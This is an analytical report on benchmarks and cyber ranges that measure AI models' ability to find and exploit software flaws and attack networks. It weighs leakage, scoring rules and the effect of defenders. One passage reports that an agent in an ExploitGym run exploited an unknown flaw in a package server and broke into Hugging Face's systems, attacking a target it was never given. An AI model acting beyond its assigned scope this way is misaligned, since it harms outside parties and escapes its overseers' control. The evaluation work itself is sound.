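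Splitting a dataset by date prevents only some of this leakage. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for finding vulnerabilities, says that PrimeVul's chronological split prevents data leakage. The split does so for a small detector that learns about flaws only from PrimeVul's training section. But PrimeVul came out in March 2024, so a general-purpose model whose developer collected web pages in 2025 may have been trained on both the training and test sections.

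A better safeguard is to use only flaws published after the model's cut-off, the date when its training data end, as in the HPTSA tests. This stops working when a newer model is tested, or if the agent can search the web during the test. Testers can instead write new tasks and keep them private, but those tasks are again artificial data.

Whether leakage exaggerates the threat depends on the kind of attack. If a test is meant to show that a model can find unknown flaws, memorized answers invalidate the result. But if a company hasn't updated its web server for two years, an attacker can use a published exploit that the model has memorized, so memorization is part of the model's real capability against old software.

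### Where synthetic data work

Real emails and network recordings contain private information, so companies seldom share them. Researchers can publish synthetic data safely, so others can repeat the experiment on the same material. Litvak adds that real phishing links often stop working within hours, and that criminals now use the same models to write their emails. Synthetic emails also let a researcher change a model's instructions while keeping everything else the same.

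In *Knowledge-to-Data*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that synthetic data can replace real data for some purposes. They had four LLMs generate a million records each of artificial Wi-Fi traffic and trained detectors only on this traffic. They then tested the detectors on recorded traffic from AWID3, a dataset in which 97% of the traffic is normal. The best type of detector had F1 scores between 0.946 and 0.956, depending on which LLM generated the training data.

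However, this success depended on real data. The LLMs worked from detailed statistical rules that the researchers had derived from 100,000 AWID3 records and refined by checking how well the resulting detectors did. AWID3 itself comes from a test network. Neural networks did worse than the other detectors, scoring from 0.67 to 0.80. To confirm that the LLM had never had access to AWID3, the researchers printed a statement from ChatGPT saying so, but a model has no reliable record of its own training data.

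Kampourakis and colleagues also tested the detector on an attack it had seen only in synthetic examples, which were made from a description. It caught 71% of the real attacks, with a precision of 73%. Since 30% of the test traffic was malicious, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 11%. If only 3% of the traffic were malicious, as in AWID3, precision would fall to about 16%. The result is a promising start for research on new attacks, but few companies could use a detector with so many false alarms.

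Synthetic data are more dependable when researchers only need to pick the best of several options. Pasini, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Security Attack Detectors Generated by LLMs*, had models write many small programs to detect two common attacks on websites, then used synthetic examples to pick the best ones. This raised the programs' scores, which favour catching attacks over avoiding false alarms, by an average of 37 percentage points for one attack and six for the other. When GPT-4 rated the programs directly, it gave nearly all of them high marks, which were unrelated to how well they worked.

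The contractor at Brandt Tiles could reasonably use synthetic emails to compare two filters or to check that a new one works at all, as long as neither filter benefits from a quirk in the emails. To estimate how many fraudulent emails will reach the staff, the contractor would need to test the filter on the company's own mail and count the false alarms.

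## Isolated challenges, planted flaws and supplied hints

A test can use real software with correctly labelled flaws and still be much easier than a real attack. To turn an attack into a scored task, a researcher chooses the target and decides what counts as success. The researcher usually also makes sure there is a way in, and often points the model towards it. A criminal looking at Brandt Tiles gets none of this help. The company may have no usable flaw, or it may have one somewhere in dozens of programs, and a successful break-in may produce nothing worth selling.

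### The one-day study

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested how much a public description of a flaw helped a GPT-4 agent exploit it. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but that some owners have not yet repaired. The researchers set up 15 in a sandbox, including flaws in WordPress plugins and a Python package. They took 14 from CVE, the public register of known flaws, and one from an academic paper. The agent had a terminal, a browser and web search. With the description, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. Without the description, it exploited one (7%).

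Fifteen flaws are too few for precise percentages. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 62% to 96% with the description and about 1% to 30% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the description clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The sample was also not random, because the researchers could use only flaws that they managed to reproduce in open-source software.

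Fang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The descriptions therefore probably helped with exploiting flaws as well as finding them. The agent also tended to keep trying variations of one type of attack instead of switching to another type when those failed.

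Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that the agent had probably copied other people's work. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. GPT-4's training data ended before 11 of the 15 flaws became public, so it probably hadn't memorised exploits for those, but an agent with web search could find them online. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access. It failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits included. Fang and colleagues had not published their prompts, code or the model's outputs, so he could not check what the agent had done.

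Rohlf is right that the study does not show GPT-4 writing exploits by itself. But a copied or memorised exploit still works against an unpatched website, so his objection matters more for judging what AI adds than for judging whether the attack works. Someone who can find a web page and copy five lines from it does not need GPT-4 to break in, although an agent could do the same faster and against more websites.

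Whether the hint is realistic depends on the target. If Brandt Tiles runs an old WordPress plugin, an attacker can often work out the version and look up its published flaws, so the test with the description is more realistic than the one without it. But an attacker has to discover the forgotten debugging page on the company's website unaided, because a developer wrote it for this one site and no public register lists it.

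### Newer models with fewer hints

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a test that answers much of Rohlf's objection. Their models had no internet access and no public exploits, only what an attacker can get when a software maker releases a security update. That is mainly the old and new versions of the code, which can be compared to find the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced eight working exploits from 18 updates to Firefox's JavaScript engine and eight from 21 updates to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The Windows flaws were newer than the models' training data, so neither copying nor memory explains those results.

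Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and used one of the "unlikely" flaws to gain full control of the machine. Such ratings are based on the assumption that an expert has to do the work, so companies that use them to decide which updates can wait may now be waiting too long. However, Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection. They also tested the Firefox engine on its own rather than inside the full browser.

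A security update is still a large hint, but newer models have also succeeded without one. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning, though this is an anecdote and gives no success rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a harder case, in which experts directed GPT-6 Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. AISI's range without a planted route is another example, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start there.

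The 7% from 2024 is therefore far out of date as a measure of what AI can do without a description. The study still shows that the same agent, facing the same flaws, can score 7% or 87% depending on whether it is given a one-paragraph description.

### Planted and real flaws in the same contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, allows a direct comparison of planted and real flaws. In the final, which ended in August 2025, autonomous systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them.

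The same systems found both kinds of flaw in the same code, so they did not succeed only because flaws had been planted. But the two counts do not show which kind was harder to find. The organisers could calculate what share of the planted flaws the systems caught, but nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained, so the 18 found could be most of them or a small fraction. A tool that finds most planted flaws may therefore not find most of the real flaws in a company's software.

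The contest also rewarded finding and repairing flaws rather than breaking in. A flaw can crash a program without giving an attacker a way to take control of the machine.

### Five benchmarks

Five widely cited benchmarks differ in how much help they give the agent and how far it has to get. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), researchers at Berkeley released CyberGym in 2025 and later built ExploitGym with a German team that had a similar idea. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes that benchmark in detail.

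| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent receives | Protections on the target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from past competitions | The puzzle, sometimes split into guided steps | Whatever the puzzle's author built in | Submitting the hidden string |
| CVE-Bench | 40 published flaws in web applications | The goal, with or without a description of the flaw | Those of the application itself | Causing one of several set kinds of damage |
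| BountyBench | 40 flaws that earned their finders a reward | Anything from no hint to a full report | Those of the application itself | Finding, exploiting or repairing the flaw, scored separately |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects | The code and a description of the flaw | Hardly relevant, since a crash is enough | An input that reproduces the flaw |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Off in the main runs, on in a second round | Running forbidden code by means of the assigned flaw |

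ExploitGym provides more help than CyberGym, yet models score much lower on it because they must produce a working exploit rather than just trigger a crash. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1% of the flaws in CyberGym. Most of ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from the same collection, but the model produced working exploits for only 107 of the 520 (21%) within two hours. Some of the remaining flaws may be impossible to exploit. A headline about "83% of vulnerabilities" would therefore lead the owner of Brandt Tiles to greatly overestimate the danger.

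Most benchmarks also give every flaw the same weight, regardless of how much an attacker could gain from it. SCONE-bench is an exception. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used it to test models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that real attackers had already exploited. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took $35 million, valued at the exchange rates on the days of the real attacks. The amount taken comes closer to measuring severity than the percentage of tasks completed. But the test included only contracts that had already been exploited, so it does not show how many worthless or secure contracts a thief would have to examine first.

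BountyBench's rewards also put a price on each flaw, but a reward is what a company will pay for a warning, which may be far more or less than a criminal could earn from the flaw. Neither measure would work well for Brandt Tiles, whose order database has little resale value but is essential to the business.

### ExploitGym with its defences on

In ExploitGym's main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off several standard defences. One places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an exploit cannot simply jump to a known address. Others detect when an attacker has overwritten part of memory, or confine the damage from a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For the Linux kernel, the researchers could also restrict features that let ordinary users reach more of its code.

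Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks under these conditions and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The researchers then switched on the defences and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. An older model, GPT-5.4, fell from 54 to three.

Defences that most computers already have therefore stopped most of these exploits, though their effect was somewhat smaller than the drop suggests. Each model had made only one attempt per task, and the researchers reran only the successes, some of which were presumably lucky and would have failed a second time even with the defences off.

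Another rule makes the models look weaker than they are. A solution counts only if it uses the assigned flaw, and an AI judge checks this. GPT-5.5 captured the hidden string in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it took another route, often because it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. The rule makes sense for a controlled comparison, but a real attacker can use any flaw that works.

An agent in ExploitGym cannot be sure that a task has a solution, because the researchers had no working exploit for many of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unusable and gave up. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved seven, while the older Opus 4.6 spent an average of 67 minutes and solved 15. An attacker facing a real company likewise has to keep deciding whether to continue or try somewhere else.

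Scores have risen since the original paper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached 42.4% on ExploitGym in September 2026, against 30.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures may not be comparable with the original ones. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* lists 25.95% for GPT-5.5, about twice the 13% in the original paper, which would suggest that OpenAI tested under more generous conditions. However, CyberMaterial attributes the 25.95% to a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version.

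Models taking this test have also attacked a target that the testers did not give them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on models without their usual safeguards. Decipher reports that an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The benchmark was not designed to measure whether an agent could find its own target and route, as this one did.

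### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Suppose one agent can solve problems that would take an expert ten hours, and another can solve problems that would take a hundred. If the hardest task in the benchmark would take an expert eight hours, both agents score 100%. When scores are just below 100%, the differences between them may come from a few faulty or ambiguous tasks rather than from skill.

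CyberGym scores were approaching the ceiling by mid-2026. Machine Heart lists 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the two OpenAI models were more than 13 percentage points apart on ExploitGym. Epoch AI found that near-ceiling scores on older benchmarks had contributed to confusion about Mythos Preview by hiding its large lead over GPT-5.5 in exploit development. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture Mythos Preview's abilities when Anthropic released it.

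Some practitioners dismissed public tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, as saying that his agents needed at most four weeks to top all the public tests of hacking skill. By late 2025, his team had concluded that the tests were "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater's firm sells an alternative to such tests, and "useless" goes too far, since ExploitGym still separated the leading models a year later. But new tests do soon become too easy. AISI had expected its hardest simulated network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

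Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had gained full control of the engine in 21 of the 41 cases, and that none of the other models they ran had done so in any. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a score of 100%, so the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement.

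OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the old flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original.

Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests may also differ in difficulty and scoring. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the 100% combines the abilities the model showed over five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI reports the newer results as how often the model managed to run code of its choice, which is a stricter standard. GPT-6 Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the newer test, so it was not relying on memorisation alone.

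Once a model gets a perfect score on ExploitBench, its tasks can no longer show whether the next model is better. But the score does not mean that GPT-6 Astra can break into any company whose staff use Chrome.

### Why researchers still use isolated tasks

If an agent fails to take over a whole network, the result alone does not show which skill it lacked, but an isolated task can. ExploitBench divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically. Cheng and colleagues found that all the models could trigger the flaws. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models got any further inside V8's sandbox, the barrier that confines damage, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. A browser maker can learn from this that the sandbox still stops most models but not the best one.

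Isolated tasks are also easy to repeat. Xiao and colleagues had three models try to trigger each of the 18 Firefox flaws 50 times. Mythos Preview triggered seven of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so for only one. Consistency matters to attackers because a failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner. Controlled tasks also let Wang and colleagues change the defences while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real victim.

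The most practical argument for such tests is that they give early warning. AISI has results on capture-the-flag challenges, sorted by difficulty, for models dating back to November 2022, so it can see when models begin to solve problems they previously couldn't. The security firm Irregular tests models on challenges that use real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An increase of this size is informative even if nobody can use it to estimate the number of future victims.

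OpenAI acted on such a warning before it released GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that internal tests and expert assessments meant it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached that level. When OpenAI released the model later that month, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

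## Simulated networks without active defenders

A cyber range tests whether an agent that can exploit a flaw on one machine can also reach target data on another. Researchers build a small network of virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software, and fill it with servers, user accounts, passwords and files. They give the agent a machine to attack from, usually with standard penetration-testing tools, and a goal such as copying a particular database. After each attempt, they restore the network to its original state.

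Researchers may score an agent by hiding flags on the machines and counting how many it collects, by counting the machines it takes over, or by dividing the attack into steps and recording how far it gets.

### From separate tasks to whole networks

*AUTOATTACKER* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to automate what intruders do after a break-in. The researchers set up several virtual machines running Windows and Linux and wrote 14 attack tasks, ranging from basic to advanced. GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time and sometimes wrote commands for the wrong program, so they built a scaffold with separate parts for summarising events, planning and choosing the next action, and stored earlier actions for reuse. With this scaffold, and at its least random setting, GPT-4 completed all 14 tasks. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 failed most of them.

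GPT-4 earned its perfect score on separate attacks, and the work focused on what happens once an intruder already controls a computer. The score therefore does not mean that GPT-4 could have crossed a company's network. Xu and colleagues also explain that a long attack is harder than a collection of short ones because a single failed step breaks the sequence.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested longer attacks on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They based the networks partly on real breaches, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The Equifax attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months, found unprotected passwords on a web server and took data from 48 databases.

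The best earlier system, running Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in three of the 40 networks, while Singer and colleagues' own system, Incalmo, succeeded in 37 with the same model. In Incalmo, the LLM only decides what to do next, such as which machine to search, and specialised programs carry out the work. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes. Much smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks, so Incalmo's success rate reflects the scaffold's quality at least as much as the model's abilities.

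It also reflects a generous scoring rule. Singer and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the system obtained at least one key asset, such as the records in one of several databases. At Brandt Tiles, stealing the customer list would count as a success even if the agent never reached the orders.

A stricter scoring rule can make similar results look much worse. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour in each of eight networks of two to 30 machines from the same platform. The model captured 67 of 164 flags (41%). It captured at least one flag in six of the eight networks, so its success rate under the more generous rule would be 75% if each flag counted as a key asset.

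### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which researchers can also use to score the attack.

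In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. The apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck. Results from AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, make a real improvement more likely. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (a computer system that runs machinery). The earlier version of Mythos Preview could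 not finish it, but the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts.

AISI warned that Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never had a proper chance to attack that equipment.

Average step counts need similar care. An agent that completes 22 of 32 steps (69%) has stolen nothing from the protected database, because the theft comes at the end. But a criminal who got that far into a real network might give up on the database and encrypt whatever was within reach. A range with one fixed goal would record that attack as a failure.

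AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. After later tests, it still listed performance against defended company systems among the things its evidence did not show, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

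A test without defenders is more realistic for Brandt Tiles than for a bank, because nobody watches the company's network when the contractor is away. Singer and colleagues note that even a company as large as Equifax had rules for spotting stolen data but was not actively monitoring them. However, The Last Ones also lacked defensive software, and most office computers have at least an antivirus program. The results therefore apply best to companies that have neither monitoring nor defensive software.

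### Zero Energy

AISI removed some of these advantages in Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. Its builders did not deliberately include a route through it, so nobody knew beforehand whether an attack could succeed.

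AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although Thesis9 reports that AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The often-quoted time of five hours was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. According to Constantin, the model's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five months AISI spent building the range are little help in comparing the models with people, because building a network is a different task from breaking into it.

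The models' behaviour surprised AISI as much as their scores. They went beyond applying known methods by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This weakens the common objection that agents succeed in ranges only by following a trail the designers have laid. The models are also unlikely to have found a solution online, because they had no internet access. Agents do look up solutions when they can. In a commercial training network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, one run of Opus 4.6 collected 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers discarded the result because the agent had looked up published solutions.

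Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this network. Even by a cautious estimate, its true success rate is probably above 73%. But several features of the test limit how far the result applies to real companies.

AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without the cyber safeguards meant to make it refuse or limit its help with hacking. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a criminal with an ordinary account can do today. It better reflects what approved testers can do with fewer restrictions, and what criminals could do if they got around the safeguards or if a similarly capable model became freely available.

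A mistake in the setup also let the models reach more internal systems from the start than AISI intended, though they had no login details. AISI describes this as effectively "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold in the network. The result is strong evidence that the models can move through a well-built network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test these two starting points separately.

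Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Small networks are common in this kind of test. The eight ranges that Liu and colleagues built contain 156 internal machines, or about 20 each. A smaller network gives the attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it could make an attack harder or easier. Real users could also help or hinder the attacker. An employee at Brandt Tiles might click on a fraudulent link, or phone the contractor because the order database is behaving strangely.

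Zero Energy's main limitation is that it had automated controls but no person or agent to look at the alarms and respond. As Thesis9 notes, the test therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

AISI nevertheless says readers should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the abilities of the two Astra models, which never failed a completed run. But the result is not a floor for how often the models would succeed against a guarded company, because a good security team could push their success rate well below 100%.

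### What alarms would do to a long attack

A simple calculation shows how much a security team might change the results. Suppose an attack has n steps, and at each one the defenders have the same chance p of catching the attacker and stopping the attack. If the steps are independent, the attacker's chance of finishing unseen is:

P = (1 − p)^n

If an attacker has a 5% chance of being caught at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the chance of finishing without being caught is about 19% (0.95^32). At 1% per step, it is about 72%. A little over 2% per step would stop half of all attacks.

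An attacker must be able to complete the steps as well as avoid detection. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts with nobody watching. If its true success rate were 60%, it would finish undetected about 12% of the time with a 5% chance of detection at each step, and about 43% of the time with a 1% chance. These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured the chance of detection at each step.

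The assumption of independence is doubtful. If security software fails to recognise the attacker's tools at one step, it will probably miss them at the next. If nobody reads the alarms, all 32 steps go unnoticed. Suppose that half of all companies have nobody watching, while the others catch an intruder 10% of the time at each step. The average is still 5% per step, but the attacker always finishes at the unwatched companies and finishes about 3% of the time at the others. The overall success rate is then about 52%, compared with 19% if the steps were independent.

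Differences between steps have the opposite effect. Part of the attack in The Last Ones is reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works. An attacker can do that on another computer, where the victim's defenders cannot see it. Other steps may be very easy to detect. In an extreme case, 31 steps are invisible and one always brings an immediate response, so the attacker never finishes. But the average chance of detection is about 3% per step, for which the formula gives the attacker a 36% chance of finishing.

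The formula also assumes that defenders stop an attack as soon as they notice it, but an automated attack may finish before they can. Incalmo's successful attacks took less than an hour, so a security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm would have been too late every time, even if the alarm had gone off in the first minute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy would give a team that was monitoring alarms much more time. But if the attack began at six on a Friday evening and nobody looked at the alarms until nine on Monday morning, the attacker would have 63 hours, which is typically enough for either Astra model to finish.

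Speed can also give an attacker away, because an agent that tries hundreds of things in a few minutes does not look like an office worker. In a range that does not penalise alarms, the agent has no reason to slow down or hide, so it may be noisier than it would be if told to stay hidden.

An agent that is good at attacking networks may not be good at evading detection. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On tasks about evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%. That score cannot simply replace p in the formula, but it suggests that tests without defenders omit something the models still find difficult.

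### When the network fights back

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared attacks on the same simulated networks with and without defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders were also AI agents, running either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model called alias2-mini. They could read the network's logs, block connections, stop programs, change passwords and cut off machines. In one set of tests, each attack lasted an hour.

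| Network | Flags lost with no defender | Flags lost with one machine defended | Flags lost with every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine helped little. On the smaller network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through another with the same flaw. On the larger network, one run with a defender ended with 21 flags lost, one more than without a defender. That difference is presumably due to chance and shows how much single runs can vary.

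Defending every machine stopped the attack completely. One agent with administrator rights over the whole network did as well as 30 agents, at a cost of a few dollars. However, the defenders of the 30-machine network succeeded by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable, and the score counted only the flags they saved. If someone defended Brandt Tiles this way, customers could not check stock and staff could not take orders. The company would avoid the theft but suffer roughly the same disruption that a ransom gang would threaten.

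The zeros are also stronger evidence that AI defenders can prepare a network than that they can catch intruders. The smaller model finished its first round of repairs and restrictions in three to five minutes, and Opus 4.6 took four to 15. The attacker had needed more than 20 minutes to capture a first flag even on the undefended networks, so the defenders had closed the ways in before it was ready to use them. An administrator could have taken many of the same precautions a week before the attack.

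Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs training for governments and armed forces. Here the defenders had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and administrator passwords. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. In an exercise based on a technology company, a defender running Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines lost by 45% and slowed the attacker's progress by a factor of three.

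On the technology company's network, the smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left alone. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of part of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Counting every detected attack as stopped would have made this network look almost safe.

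The experiment supports the view that undefended ranges overstate an attacker's chances, but it gives no general figure for how much. The defenders' effect ranged from none to stopping the attack completely, depending on how many machines they covered and how well they responded. No human security team took part. Most of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES or the security company Alias Robotics, which have a commercial interest in the approach. The attacker was also weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy. A newer model might get past these defenders, although the defenders could use a newer model too.

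AI attackers may not keep their advantage once both sides use the same models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which agents attacked and defended at the same time, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. The contest's networks were much simpler, however, and few small companies have an agent defending them.

### A network described as defended

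The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton says it has already tested models on "a live, defended" network. Its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks 18 American and Chinese models. Half of each model's score comes from finding flaws in software without seeing the source code. The other half depends on how far the model gets through an intrusion into a Windows network, with and without an employee's stolen login.

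Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49. Booz Allen says Mythos was the only model able to carry out the whole attack, although its ranking lists four models as having reached the final objective. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a commentary by a security specialist, suggests this is because full marks seem to require a model to reach the objective reliably, and the others managed it only occasionally. In the ranking's second edition, less than a week later, GPT-6 Astra also received full marks.

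It is unclear how much defence the models faced. Booz Allen mentions intrusion sensors and security logs, but it used them to verify how far each model had got. It also told some models to stay hidden, an instruction that OpenAI's general model refused but its specialised cyber model did not. But the intrusion score depends on how far a model gets, and Sanabria assumes that no security controls or active defenders were trying to stop the attacks. If so, the index should be grouped with The Last Ones rather than with the experiments of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

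Sanabria considers the index's target a reasonable choice, because most companies that attackers break into have simple Microsoft networks. He also thinks that real attacks are usually simpler than capture-the-flag challenges, because criminals want easy money rather than a test of their skills. His main complaints are that a good score does not mean a model can hack any company, and that Booz Allen published no costs. He argues that most criminals might not bother if an attack cost tens of thousands of dollars. High costs now seem a less likely obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost about $168. The doubt about the defenders is harder to dismiss, because Booz Allen's claim that two-thirds of the models reliably got into "a defended network" depends on what the defences were doing.

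## Why a test can also understate the threat

Tests without defenders make an AI attacker look more successful than it would be on a guarded network, but other features of the same tests understate the threat. Testers usually fix the model, scaffold and budget in advance, while a criminal gang can pay for longer attempts, rewrite its tools after each failure, train the model further or switch to another.

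### What $36 of computing can add

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much such improvements might help. Their imagined adversary has a fixed amount of computing power and no outside help, such as a stronger model or solutions from the web. This adversary can still improve an agent in five ways:

- restart the task from the beginning after a failure
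- let the agent take more steps in each attempt
- have the model study its last failed attempt and rewrite its instructions for the next one
- train the model on its own successful attempts at similar tasks
- have the model redesign its scaffold, and keep the version that does best on practice tasks

Hacking suits these methods because success is usually easy to recognise. An attacker who gets a command to run on the Brandt Tiles web server can see that it worked, so no expert has to grade the agent's attempts.

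Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open model from 2024, on puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. They set aside 54 puzzles for practice and 36 for the test. The basic agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the instructions after each failure, raised that score to over 81% with eight hours on a high-end H100 chip, which cost less than $36. Training the model on only 33 of its own successes also helped, but longer training made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

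Part of the gain comes from a change in scoring. The 58% is the score for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The gains also shrank as the researchers allowed more attempts and steps, partly because the agent often repeated the same command without making progress. Because the model is old and the puzzles are easy, the 40% should not be used to correct the results of other tests. But the experiment shows that someone with a little money and no expertise can improve an agent considerably.

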